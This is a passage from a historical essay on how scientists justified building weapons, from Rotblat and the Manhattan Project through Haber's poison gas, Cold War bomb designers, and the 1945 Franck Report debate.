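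The historian Martin Sherwin asked Rotblat why he had acted differently from people who had joined for the same reason. Rotblat suggested that he felt more responsible because he had started the work in Britain on his own initiative. He had also needed months of what he called mental torture to talk himself into it, which may be why he remembered his terms for joining so well. He did not dismiss the race argument entirely, and wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

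### What the army thought it was building

On 27 March 1945 Groves made a record of a conversation with Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who had asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. In the account that Byers (2002) quotes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, Groves answered that he had heard no such rumors and explained what a "complete mess" flinching would make of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. They agreed that the defeat of Germany "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

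Groves saw that the race would soon no longer justify the work. In the passage Byers quotes, Groves did not say why the work was still necessary, and the only specific harm from stopping that he mentioned was damage to reputations.

Officials had never planned to use the bomb only against Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb and generally favored a concentration of Japanese ships, reasoning that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". Early in 1945 Goudsmit told the major whom Groves had assigned to him that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, since the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that if the Americans had such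 a weapon, "we are going to use it".

Wellerstein says the project's aims gradually shifted from deterrence to striking first, and from Germany to Japan. He notes that scientists who later opposed using the bomb can look as if they had changed their minds, when in fact the aims had changed. The record from 1943 suggests that some scientists had already misunderstood those aims. They had made their work conditional on the threat of a German bomb, but the army had never agreed to that condition.

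### Why the others stayed

Rotblat based his explanation of why others stayed on conversations he had before he gave notice and on much later ones. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others planned to stay out of it until peace, because they accepted that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

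Rotblat counted all of these people as a minority with a social conscience, unlike the majority who were content to let others decide.

Only the argument that the bomb would save American lives is a justification for finishing it. Curiosity and fear for one's career explain why a scientist might stay, but they give nobody else a reason to want the work to succeed. Scientists who stayed out of curiosity needed only the test, which took place on 16 July. That left three weeks before Hiroshima for the debate they had put off about using the bomb.

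### "Impact of the Gadget"

Robert Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945, when he was confident that Germany would lose, he put up notices for a meeting in the building that housed the laboratory's cyclotron, a particle accelerator. He titled the meeting "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb), as a joke about the solemn lectures he had sat through at Princeton on the impact of one thing on another. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson told him it was none of their business and invited him to come.

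About twenty people came, and they intensely discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion and gave a new reason to continue. Governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. He argued that if they did so without knowing about atomic bombs, they would plan a peace that didn't account for them. The military might well keep the bomb secret after the war if nobody had demonstrated it, and other countries would eventually be able to build their own. The group agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it. "With missionary zeal, we resumed our work," Wilson wrote.

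When Wilson described the meeting in 1982, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he began, "We came to the rationalization", and then broke off to say that they had discussed many possibilities. One word in a conversation is weak evidence, since people often say "rationalization" when they mean reasoning, and what the group did afterwards is a better guide.

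The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the first test. By the time of the test, it was too late to do what the group had agreed on, and Wilson does not mention anyone calling another meeting. A defender could rightly say that the new organization would still need to know about the bomb, but that is a reason to reveal it, not to drop it on a city. Wilson felt betrayed when the United States used the bomb on Japan without a peaceful demonstration.

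The scientists at the meeting resolved to demonstrate the bomb, but Oppenheimer had a further reason to want the work finished. He had already told the army that a test would not be enough. The previous autumn Captain William Parsons, who was preparing the bomb for combat, had complained to Groves about "tender souls" who might hope never to use it. Oppenheimer forwarded the complaint with a letter saying that Parsons had misjudged the mood of the laboratory, but agreeing that it was a fallacy to regard a controlled test as the culmination of its work.

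Wilson's later account makes the meeting odder still. Writing 25 years after the test, he wondered why the defeat of Germany had not made him reconsider, and said, "The thought never occurred to me." But he had called a meeting about almost exactly that question a few months before the defeat. Perhaps the answer he got then satisfied him so well that he did not think to ask again when Germany fell. He regretted not leaving. In a documentary that Word and Silence quotes, he said that they had worked like automatons, that he would like to think he would have "walked away from Los Alamos at that time", and that he could not understand why he hadn't.

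### Momentum

Richard Feynman didn't blame himself for joining the bomb project. He said that what he "did immorally" was to forget why he was doing the work, so that when Germany was defeated it never crossed his mind to reconsider. "I simply didn't think," he said.

By the definition used here, Feynman was not rationalizing, because he carried on without a reason instead of adopting a new one to protect himself. Victor Weisskopf, another physicist who joined out of fear of a Nazi bomb, described how this could happen. At first he secretly hoped the technical difficulties would be impossible to overcome. As he and his colleagues got deeper into the daily work, their misgivings faded and finishing the job became the aim. They also spent their days estimating how many people the bomb would kill, and he thought discussing this constantly had numbed them to it.

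In *Oppenheimer*, the sociologist Charles Thorpe (2006) argues that the schedule did more than any idea to keep people at work. On 1 March 1945 Oppenheimer set up the Cowpuncher Committee to "ride herd on" the plutonium bomb, and it met weekly to set deadlines for every team. McAllister Hull, a young soldier who ran the casting of explosives, ate five meals a day and slept on his desk for the last few weeks before the test. The physicist Bernard Feld remembered working at least fifteen hours a day with a "kind of tunnel vision". The metallurgist Ed Hammel said that Oppenheimer had forbidden him and his colleagues to join political discussions, partly because these used up working time.

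Oppenheimer said that the bomb scientists had never worked harder than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb. If fear of Germany had been driving the work, one would expect it to have slowed down then.

The closest comparison to Los Alamos is the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had mostly solved their technical problems and had time to talk. Franck's committee, which opposed bombing Japan without warning, worked there. But Thorpe notes that Chicago also had Franck and Szilard, was in a city, and had scientists who already distrusted the project's management because of quarrels with DuPont, which had taken over plutonium production. Overwork alone can hardly explain the silence at Los Alamos, since Wilson found an evening to discuss the bomb there and twenty people came. Rotblat's case is not a fair comparison either, because he left before the most intense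 months.

At the 1954 government hearings on whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained how a promising new design had changed scientists' attitudes to the hydrogen bomb. When you see something that is "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

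Oppenheimer's phrase is famous as a confession about the lure of clever engineering, but the order of events in it is just as important. In the race argument, the reason for building comes first and can run out before the work is done. Oppenheimer described people who build first and look for reasons later, so nothing that happens in the meantime can stop them. He had told the Los Alamos scientists much the same in November 1945, when he called the work "an organic necessity" that a scientist could not stop, although Rotblat had stopped working on the bomb eleven months earlier.

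### The case for staying

The best defense of those who stayed is that the war was not over. The fighting on Okinawa went on into June, and the Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November 1945 and expected a massive loss of life. A scientist who had joined to beat Germany could reasonably have decided in May that the bomb was now worth finishing to end the war with Japan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* quotes one of the bomb physicists, who recalled that thousands were dying every day and that "To stop this slaughter nothing seemed too terrible." He regretted only that the government had not tried a demonstration first.

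In 1946 the official US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still dispute this. The scientists did not have the survey in the spring of 1945 and knew little about Japan's position, so its conclusion is of limited use in judging them. With the information they had, finishing the bomb to end the war was a defensible choice.

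It is less clear how many of them made that choice. Some had wanted to win the war from the start. The chemist George Kistiakowsky hesitated to join Los Alamos because he doubted the bomb would be ready in time and wanted to do something useful for the war. Germany's defeat gave someone with that aim no reason to reconsider.

According to Rotblat, many others came to support using the bomb against Japan as they learned how cruelly it treated prisoners. This gave them a second reason for the work before the threat from Germany had fully passed, and it was a respectable reason to change their minds. Wilson was not one of them. "I thought we were fighting the Nazis, not the Japanese particularly," he said.

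Others found their reason much later, among them Murray Peshkin, a nineteen-year-old soldier who did calculations for Feynman. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Murray Peshkin's Interview* (2008), he said that the race with Germany had been a powerful incentive, and that after it ended most people on the project went on at the same pace "without giving it a moment's thought". They hated the Japanese and cheered when they heard about Hiroshima. He still thought the United States had been right to build the bomb, but for what he called a totally different reason. He thought that once physicists had discovered fission, the Americans and the Soviets could not have trusted each other, so both would have had to build one.

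Peshkin was unusually open about having worked out this reason afterwards. It may well be sound, but it is also the race argument with the Soviet Union in Germany's place, and it is close to what Groves had said at the Chadwicks' dinner table. If a scientist accepts a new enemy each time the old one is no longer a threat, the race argument will never give him a reason to stop.

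## Shortening or preventing war: gas chemists and Cold War bomb designers

Some of the scientists who finished the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat wanted to end the war with Japan. Thirty years earlier, German chemists had defended poison gas as a way to end the First World War. After 1945, some designers of nuclear weapons claimed that their bombs would make another world war impossible.

Scientists who make this argument predict that the weapon will shorten a war or prevent one, and they claim that it is no worse than the weapons armies already use. If both are true, building the weapon saves lives without new cruelty. This reasoning does not depend on fear of an enemy's program, as Rotblat's did, so scientists who accept it can continue after learning that the enemy has none. But they do have a reason to stop if the weapon fails to shorten or prevent war.

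### Haber's prediction

In January 1915 Fritz Haber was recruiting young chemists and physicists for a special gas unit. In Brussels he met Otto Hahn, a 35-year-old chemist serving as an acting officer on the Western Front. Hahn objected that using poison would violate the Hague Convention, an international agreement on the laws of war. Haber replied that gas would shorten the war and so save lives, according to *Denn schließlich hatte ich doch selbst diese Tragödie mit ausgelöst* (Forschung Frankfurt, 2004), a university magazine article about Hahn. By early July Hahn was monitoring gas attacks on the Eastern Front, according to *For the Sake of Science* (Distillations, 2021).

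Haber had not answered the objection, since a weapon can save lives and still be illegal. He addressed the legal question only after the war, before a committee of the German parliament. In 1899 governments had agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. Haber argued that the cylinders at Ypres were not projectiles, and that German gas shells also contained explosive. Friedrich and James call this a "legalistic shell game", but they accept his claim that the French had fired gas grenades as early as August 1914.

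He probably believed what he told Hahn. Early in the war he wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germans had a duty to win a peace that would "make the return of such a war impossible for generations". He also thought modern weapons succeed mainly by breaking the enemy's nerve for a while. By that reasoning, gas would drive soldiers out of their trenches and force a surrender before artillery and machine guns could kill millions more.

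Haber thought gas could shorten the war only if the war ended before the enemy had good protection and more dangerous gases of its own. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff, one of the commanders of the German army, that using mustard gas made sense only if Germany could exploit its head start and win within a year. This deadline suggests that he believed his argument and wasn't merely using it as an excuse.

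### Three and a half more years

The surprise worked at Ypres. German troops captured 60 guns and a large stretch of ground, but the army command had doubted the new weapon and had too few reserves ready to go further. An officer on the staff of the gas units later wrote that a decisive advance would otherwise have been possible. Haber's defenders can fairly say that the generals wasted his best chance. He did not get another chance like it, because Allied soldiers had crude masks within weeks and the British released chlorine that September.

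Some people had expected this. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary just after the attack that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us" (quoted in Mattox, 2020, *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*). A few people had given the same warning to Haber and the army command, who ignored it.

Germany first used mustard gas in July 1917. British chemists identified it within days, but it still caused more than 14,000 British casualties in three weeks, more than all earlier gas attacks combined. The French began producing it a year later. Germany had the head start Haber had asked for but did not win, so gas had failed by his own test. By the armistice in November 1918, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition fired by German forces, 35 percent by French forces, 25 percent by British forces and 20 percent by American forces.

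The armies had by then used gas for three and a half years, and it had killed some 90,000 people. Mattox sets out the reasoning on both sides as a syllogism: whoever kills the most enemies will win, gas will kill more of them, and so gas will win the war. This proved wrong. Friedrich and James say that Germany's economic collapse finally ended the war. The historian Sheffield (2021), in *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, agrees that gas was not the war-winning weapon both sides had hoped for, but thinks it played a significant role in the Allied victory of 1918. If so, it may have shortened the war slightly by helping to defeat Haber's own country.

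Haber's other invention, a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, almost certainly lengthened the war. German factories used the ammonia to make explosives when the British blockade cut off imported nitrates. Without it, Germany would have run out of munitions in 1915. Carl Duisberg, an industrialist who served on the army's gas committee, said in 1919 that everyone would have been better off if the chemical industry had not tried so hard.

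### Gas compared with shells

The comparison with other weapons was easier to defend. Benedict Crowell, the US Assistant Secretary of War, reported that only 3 or 4 percent of gas casualties died when armies had masks, and he called gas one of the most humane weapons. Mattox puts the death rate over the whole war at about 7 percent, with about 12 percent of casualties permanently disabled. In a 1920 speech to German officers, translated in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, Haber said that gas was no more cruel than flying metal and did not mutilate. He admitted that there were no statistics yet on later illness.

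The low death rate depended on masks. Many Russian soldiers were poorly equipped, and all sides kept looking for gases that would get past their enemies' masks.

A low death rate among gas casualties would show that gas saved lives if armies had used it in place of high explosive, but they used both. Deaths from gas were therefore mostly additional unless gas also shortened the war, so the low death rate could not support Haber's argument once the prediction of a shorter war had failed. Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who wrote the US Army's 1928 study of casualties, gave a less humane reason to value a weapon that wounds without killing, which was that each wounded soldier kept four or five other people busy.

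Mattox objects that whether a weapon is humane depends on how much needless suffering it causes, regardless of how many people it kills. He quotes Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major who saw a gas attack at Ypres and wrote that his men had died "like rats in a trap". Shepard added that his regiment would take no more prisoners, so the gas also made some of the later fighting more brutal.

In the same 1920 speech, Haber explained that each new gas shook soldiers in a new way and tested their morale again. This is compatible with calling gas humane, since frightening soldiers into surrender may be kinder than killing them. But fear was a large part of what gas did to people, and the casualty figures don't include it.

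### Four chemists look back

Haber never regretted his work on gas. In 1923 he told the parliamentary inquiry that people had greatly exaggerated the physical effects of the chlorine cloud, and cited his own recovery within days after a test cloud caught him. ChemistryViews reports that the first attack, at Ypres, left more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured, somewhat higher than the usual figures. Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, also a chemist, had called chemical warfare a "perversion of science", according to the University of Stuttgart. She took her own life shortly after the attack, but it is uncertain how far gas was the reason.

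Haber also had a patriotic reason for his work, which did not depend on his predictions about gas coming true. His maxim was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland", and he ran his institute by it. He may have sincerely believed that gas would save lives, but the belief may not have made much difference to what he did.

In his autobiography, Hahn wrote that he "felt profoundly ashamed" when he found Russian soldiers dying slowly after a gas attack he had taken part in. He tried to help them breathe with the Germans' own life-saving equipment but could not save them. Early in 1918 Haber told him that the war was lost, which removed the reason Haber had given him in Brussels, but Hahn continued with the gas attacks. As a soldier, he could not simply resign as Rotblat later did.

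Hahn wrote that the experience had made him see the senselessness of war, a judgment about war in general more than about his own part in it. In 1957, however, when he was 78 and had little to lose, he and 17 other German nuclear scientists publicly refused to take any part in work on nuclear weapons.

In 1918, aged 25, James Conant ran production of a poison gas at a secret plant in Willoughby, Ohio, where only three of more than 560 men knew the full purpose from the start. The war ended just as the plant was about to increase its output, and the gas was never used. *The Deadliest Weapon of War That Was Never Actually Used*, by his granddaughter Jennet Conant, quotes his memoir, in which he wrote that he could not see in 1917, and still could not see in 1968, why killing a man with a shell was better than attacking his lungs or skin. He thought that all war was immoral and that, logically,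 "the 100 percent pacifist has the only impregnable position".

Conant's comparison of gas with high explosive is a good reply to anyone who condemned the first while ordering the second. But it shows only that the two weapons should be judged alike, so it could equally be a reason to reject both. Conant was less convincing about civilians. General Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, objected that the wind could carry gas to women and children behind the lines. Conant answered that critics had made the same complaint about submarines, and that in the Second World War bombing civilians had become almost an objective. Bandura would call this an advantageous comparison, and the bombing of cities in the 1940s could not make it acceptable to gas a village in 1918.

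Conant's defense contained no prediction, so events between 1917 and 1968 could not have refuted it. His colleagues disagreed about the merits of gas. Winford Lee Lewis, after whom the army named the gas made at Willoughby, called gas "merciful" and imagined a chemical that would put whole armies to sleep. Frank Dorsey, another officer at the plant, told Congress that gas was here to stay because it was "effective in killing men, which is the business of war".

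The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov worked for nearly three decades at the secret institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents. He told Latvian Radio, in LSM's *Novichok co-creator*, that he took the job purely for the money. The official reason for the work was that the country needed chemical weapons to defend itself, and he concluded that it was "perhaps not that bad". He was not a patriot and regularly listened to Voice of America. He took part in research and testing but did not make the agent himself.

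Mirzayanov adopted the defense argument after he had taken the job, so it is a doubtful explanation of why he was there. It was also a poor argument for a secret weapon, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists.

Still, Mirzayanov spoke out when the reason for the work lapsed. According to a reporter's account in the NZ Herald, the scientists who spoke out reasoned that after the Cold War, Russia and the United States were on friendly terms and nobody needed nerve agents. Work on the new agent had continued even though Moscow had promised to halt its chemical weapons programs. Mirzayanov had taken an oath of secrecy when he joined the institute, his wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992). He broke it in 1992 with a newspaper article, and the authorities charged him with treason.

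In 2020 the German government announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with Novichok. Mirzayanov apologized to Navalny on television for taking part in "this criminal business", according to The Moscow Times' *Novichok Creator Apologizes to Alexei Navalny* (2020). Of the four chemists, only he risked prison to expose the program he had worked for.

### Ted Taylor's answer to his mother

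In the Second World War the main European powers stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other, whereas Japan used it in China, which could not retaliate in kind. Gas may therefore have deterred gas attacks, but it did not deter war. Nuclear weapons designers hoped their weapons would deter war. That required a weapon so much worse than others that nobody would dare to start a war, so they could not argue, as Haber and Conant did of gas, that theirs was no worse than the alternatives.

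Ted Taylor designed fission bombs at Los Alamos from 1948 to 1956. In *Ted Taylor's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), a 1992 conversation with the historian Richard Rhodes, he recalled that his mother had written to ask why he was working on a project meant to kill as many people as possible. He always answered that he and his Soviet counterparts were "the world's peacemakers" and were making war impossible.

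No one else made him defend the work. His wife disliked it, but it became what he called a family skeleton in the closet. The president, Congress and the press all approved of it.

Taylor's answer applied the same standard to both sides, since it credited Soviet designers with keeping the peace too. But it is hard to reconcile with the way the laboratories won support in Washington. They warned that the Soviets might get each new weapon first and that this would be a calamity. A defender could say that peace depended on neither side pulling far ahead. Taylor said he never had to make the argument about the Russians himself, though he understood that people had to keep repeating it.

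During the Korean War, he was also "drawing circles on 500,000 Chinese troops". In the interview, he said his answer to his mother had ignored this, along with Korea and Vietnam.

Taylor seems to have kept designing bombs for the excitement and sense of power rather than because of the peacemaker argument. He said his colleagues found it thrilling to talk every day with some of the world's most famous scientists and to solve problems whose answers were enormous numbers, and did not regard the bomb as dirty work that somebody had to do. He described feeling personal power over events as big as global war. He had arrived after being told that he could not continue in graduate school, and within two months, he said, his ego "went into orbit" and had never come down.

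### Who wanted the new bombs?

Taylor also thought the designers, whom he called "weaponeers", did more than the military or the president to drive the arms race in the 1950s. In his account, someone at a laboratory would realize a bomb could be made to burrow deep into the ground before exploding, and ask what it might be good for. Someone else would suggest submarine bases, without much thought, and before long the Air Force wanted such a bomb. He credited the hydrogen bomb to the physicists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller rather than to President Truman, who had ordered a crash program.

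Taylor worked among the people who had the ideas, so he may have overrated their importance. Governments had to pay for the bombs, and he acknowledged that requests from Washington came later. Rhodes also pointed out that Soviet physicists told Stalin in 1946 that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and were told to finish the atomic bomb first. American warnings about Soviet work were therefore partly true. The episode also supports Taylor, because scientists in both countries proposed the weapon before their leaders asked for it.

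If Taylor is even partly right, the designers' justification is weaker, because they could not say they were only supplying what peace required if they had invented many of the requirements themselves.

### Did the bombs keep the peace?

Nuclear weapons did not make war impossible, but there has been no third world war. The case that they prevented one is much stronger than any Haber could have made for gas, and his own reasoning helps explain why. He thought a new weapon could be decisive only until the enemy found protection or caught up. Masks appeared within weeks of Ypres, but nobody has found comparable protection for a city under nuclear attack. In August 1945 Japan had neither a defense nor a bomb, and it surrendered days after Nagasaki, though historians dispute how much the bombs had to do with it. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, and by the late 1960s each side could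 destroy the other's cities even if attacked first. That gave both a strong reason to avoid a direct war.

Rhodes told Taylor that the bomb had made some leaders back down, and that some of these cases were well documented. His main example was President Eisenhower, who considered using nuclear weapons against China. His advisers said no, and Rhodes and Taylor both thought this was because of fear of a Soviet response. Eisenhower worried about Soviet bombs falling on Japanese cities, from which the United States was staging its war.

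This suggests that Soviet bombs helped to stop the Americans from using theirs. But Taylor wanted a document showing that the Soviets would have invaded West Germany if the United States had not had nuclear weapons, and Rhodes did not have one. Its absence is not strong evidence against deterrence, because leaders who think an invasion is out of the question may never write down why. Still, the peace could have other explanations, such as exhaustion after two world wars or a Soviet government that never wanted to invade. Taylor said that leaders in the Cuban missile crisis were "walking away from the bomb for fear of walking into the bomb". Fear of nuclear weapons made them back away, but the weapons had also helped to cause the crisis.

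We also cannot tell from the long peace so far whether the designers made the world safe or were lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would still have been about 46 percent. Over a few centuries at that rate, a nuclear war would become very likely, and it could kill far more people than deterrence had saved.

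Even if deterrence works, it may not justify every bomb. Taylor specialized in making bombs smaller and more efficient. The best argument for small weapons is that nobody would believe a threat to destroy Moscow over an invasion of West Germany, so the United States also needed weapons to use against an advancing army. But commanders may be more tempted to use a weapon that suits a battlefield.

### Taylor's change of mind

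Taylor came to support the abolition of nuclear weapons in 1965, after he learned more about what his bombs could do while working for the Defense Department. By 1992 he wanted them abolished before 2000, unilaterally if necessary. He accepted that world-scale war had ended, expected people to argue forever about why, and did not claim that deterrence had failed. But he believed that being prepared to kill millions of innocent people is evil under any circumstances. On that view, the peacemaker argument would be wrong even if its prediction were true.

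He put the point to friends who wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. If Iraq had anthrax, he asked Rhodes, should the United States have anthrax to spread among the Iraqi population? He thought the answer was obviously no, and that the same answer should apply to nuclear bombs. One old friend replied that nuclear weapons were different because they were "absolute weapons", but could never explain what that meant. A believer in deterrence could reply more convincingly that a country with other ways to retaliate doesn't need anthrax to deter anthrax, whereas there may be no substitute for a nuclear threat.

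Taylor still called the 1950s a golden age of technology, "with a horrible result", and said, "I think I wish we hadn't done all that." He had argued about abolition with Hans Bethe and other veterans of the bomb program, and said he knew of no one else with a background in military research who wanted total abolition as quickly as he did. Even Rotblat was not quite ready to give up deterrence, and was willing to see the United Nations hold some of the weapons. Taylor said he couldn't abide that.

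## Leaving the decision to others, or trying to influence it from inside

Ted Taylor thought that weapons designers did much to decide which weapons their country would have. Many Manhattan Project scientists took a humbler view of their role and thought others should decide how to use the bomb they had built. Some colleagues thought that building it made them partly responsible for how the government used it, and that they should stay on the project and argue. Scientists put both positions in writing in June and July 1945, so we can compare their reasoning with what happened.

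### Scientists build, leaders decide

According to the division-of-labor argument, scientists should build a weapon and explain what it can do, and elected leaders should decide whether to use it. The best reason for this is democratic, since voters can remove a president but never elected the physicists. A rule that gave weapons scientists power over policy might have let Leo Szilard stop the bombing of Japan, but it would also have given power to scientists who wanted bigger bombs, such as Edward Teller, who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

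Scientists may also know too little about the military and diplomatic situation. In July 1945 the US government was secretly reading Japan's diplomatic cables. According to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, the cables revealed that the emperor wanted Soviet help to end the war but that the foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender. Senior American officials were arguing about whether to promise Japan that it could keep its emperor. The Chicago scientists who wanted the government to publish its surrender terms had not seen the cables.

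The argument's weak point is that leaders don't know what the builders know. In 1945 voters had not heard of the bomb, and few people outside the project understood what it could do or how soon other countries could make one. Byers notes that Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, without the knowledge of Congress. Deferring to the people's representatives therefore meant leaving the decision to a small group of officials. Scientists who defer to such a group have to make sure it has the relevant facts, including unwelcome ones.

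The argument also covers only the use of a weapon. Even if a president decides whether to drop a bomb, a civilian physicist still chooses whether to help make it. Lise Meitner, for example, took no decision away from anyone when she refused to work on the atomic bomb.

### The panel that saw no alternative

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to a history published by the U.S. Army. Ten days later James Franck's committee in Chicago proposed a demonstration instead. Stimson referred the scientists' views to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose members were the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory.

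The panel replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that fellow scientists disagreed about using the bomb, and it described both sides fairly. The panel itself could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph it wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

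These two statements are hard to reconcile. Physicists can predict how bright an explosion will be, but whether seeing it would make a government surrender is a political and military question. Oppenheimer later admitted, in testimony quoted in the U.S. Army history, that "We didn't know beans about the military situation". The scientists had not known whether an invasion was really inevitable. If they had taken their own disclaimer seriously, they could have reported that they were unable to judge.

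In the panel's defense, Stimson had asked for their opinion, and the committee had already made its recommendation. Their advice may have changed little, but it gave officials a scientific endorsement to cite against the scientists who objected.

The panel also judged the demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender, which was not the purpose Franck's committee had given it. According to an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the Chicago scientists were mainly worried about a postwar arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations so that the United States could credibly propose controls.

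Officials also had practical objections to a demonstration. A dud would have been embarrassing, the Japanese might have moved American prisoners to the site, and only two bombs would be ready by August. The worry about prisoners would not have applied in an American desert, where the army exploded a bomb on 16 July anyway. The army could have invited Allied observers to that test if it had been willing to risk a failure in front of them.

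### Teller's reply

In early July 1945 Szilard asked Teller, then working at Los Alamos, to support a petition against using the bomb, and Teller declined. In Teller (1945), *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he wrote that the "accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how to use it. He argued that this responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, which could happen only if the government made the facts known. He felt entitled to work only for lifting the secrecy.

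Teller's version of the division-of-labor argument is better than the panel's, because he saw that the public cannot decide about something it has never heard of. But he expected the government to lift the secrecy only when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after it had used the bomb, so the public would be judging a decision that others had already made. Although his letter argued that the bomb's makers should have no say in how it was used, he also wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for convincing everybody that the next war would be fatal.

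Teller admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He also wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections. (The transcription by Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, has "keep working" instead of "quit working", but "quit" makes better sense because Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.) If he meant it, an argument could have changed his conduct, which is not true of someone who is merely rationalizing.

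Teller sent a copy to Oppenheimer with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Decades later, he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos by saying that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure. He said he was ashamed of having let himself be talked out of "the right intention", according to the Nuclear Museum. If Teller remembered correctly, Oppenheimer gave this advice within weeks of signing the panel's recommendation to use the bomb, and seems to have considered it meddling to oppose the government's plans but not to endorse them.

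### Fieser and napalm

Louis Fieser, a chemist at Harvard University, led the team that invented napalm in 1942. American planes dropped it on Japanese cities in 1945 and on Vietnam in the 1960s, when protests against it spread across the United States. Fieser said then that inventing napalm gave him no right to judge its morality.

Fieser was correct that inventing something confers no special moral authority. But by the 1960s the effects of napalm were publicly known, and Americans with no training in chemistry were judging its use. He had as much right to judge it as they did. Teller had wanted responsibility to pass to the people once they knew the facts, and by that standard it had passed to everyone who watched the news, including Fieser.

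Fieser treated the question of whether napalm was justified as outside his competence, and so avoided having to answer it. He could have answered it and still concluded that napalm was justified, in one war or in both.

### Staying in order to be heard

The inside-influence argument is the claim that one can reduce the harm more by staying in a project than by leaving it. It has three premises:

1. The people who make the decision will hear me and take account of what I say.
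2. I will speak when it matters.
3. My staying adds less to the harm than my voice removes.

People can do the most about the second premise, but they can easily put off acting on it because a better moment may always come along. To judge the third, they have to compare the work they know they did with an effect they can only guess at.

The Chicago scientists in 1945 are a favorable test of whether insiders can influence a decision. Their laboratory had mostly finished its part of the bomb, so they added little to the harm by staying. Several were eminent, including Franck, a Nobel laureate who had joined on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top of the government. The army ordered the scientists to discuss such matters only in twos and threes, but the younger ones held seminars anyway.

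Scientists with better access to political leaders had already failed to change policy. Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to urge openness with the Soviet Union about atomic energy. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily refused, and that September the two leaders signed a document rejecting the idea. In the spring of 1945 Szilard got Einstein to write to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died before opening the letter. Szilard then went to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the American bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable".

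### The Franck Report

Franck's seven-member committee finished its report, written mostly by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, on 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began much as the Scientific Panel ended, by saying that they could not speak with authority on national policy. But they happened to know of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and concluded that they had a duty to speak.

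The committee wanted the country's highest political and military leaders to weigh the decision, and did not ask to make it itself. It wrote that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". An army censor later changed those words so that they no longer referred to people. The committee's position is compatible with democratic authority, since it was asking elected leaders to take charge of a decision that the military might otherwise make.

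The committee reasoned that scientists in other countries knew the basic physics, so the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. It saw no good defense against atomic bombs and considered American cities especially exposed. It believed that only an international agreement could protect them, and that other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. It therefore recommended that the United States first show the bomb to Allied representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan later, if the Allies and the American public approved. If an agreement looked unlikely, the committee thought it might be better to postpone even the demonstration, because other countries would start later and the American lead would grow.

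The committee estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. That judgment looks less accurate, although historians dispute what part the bombs played in the surrender. The committee knew more about physics and industry than about the Japanese government. Its record supports the view that scientists should speak up about what they know and be modest about the rest.

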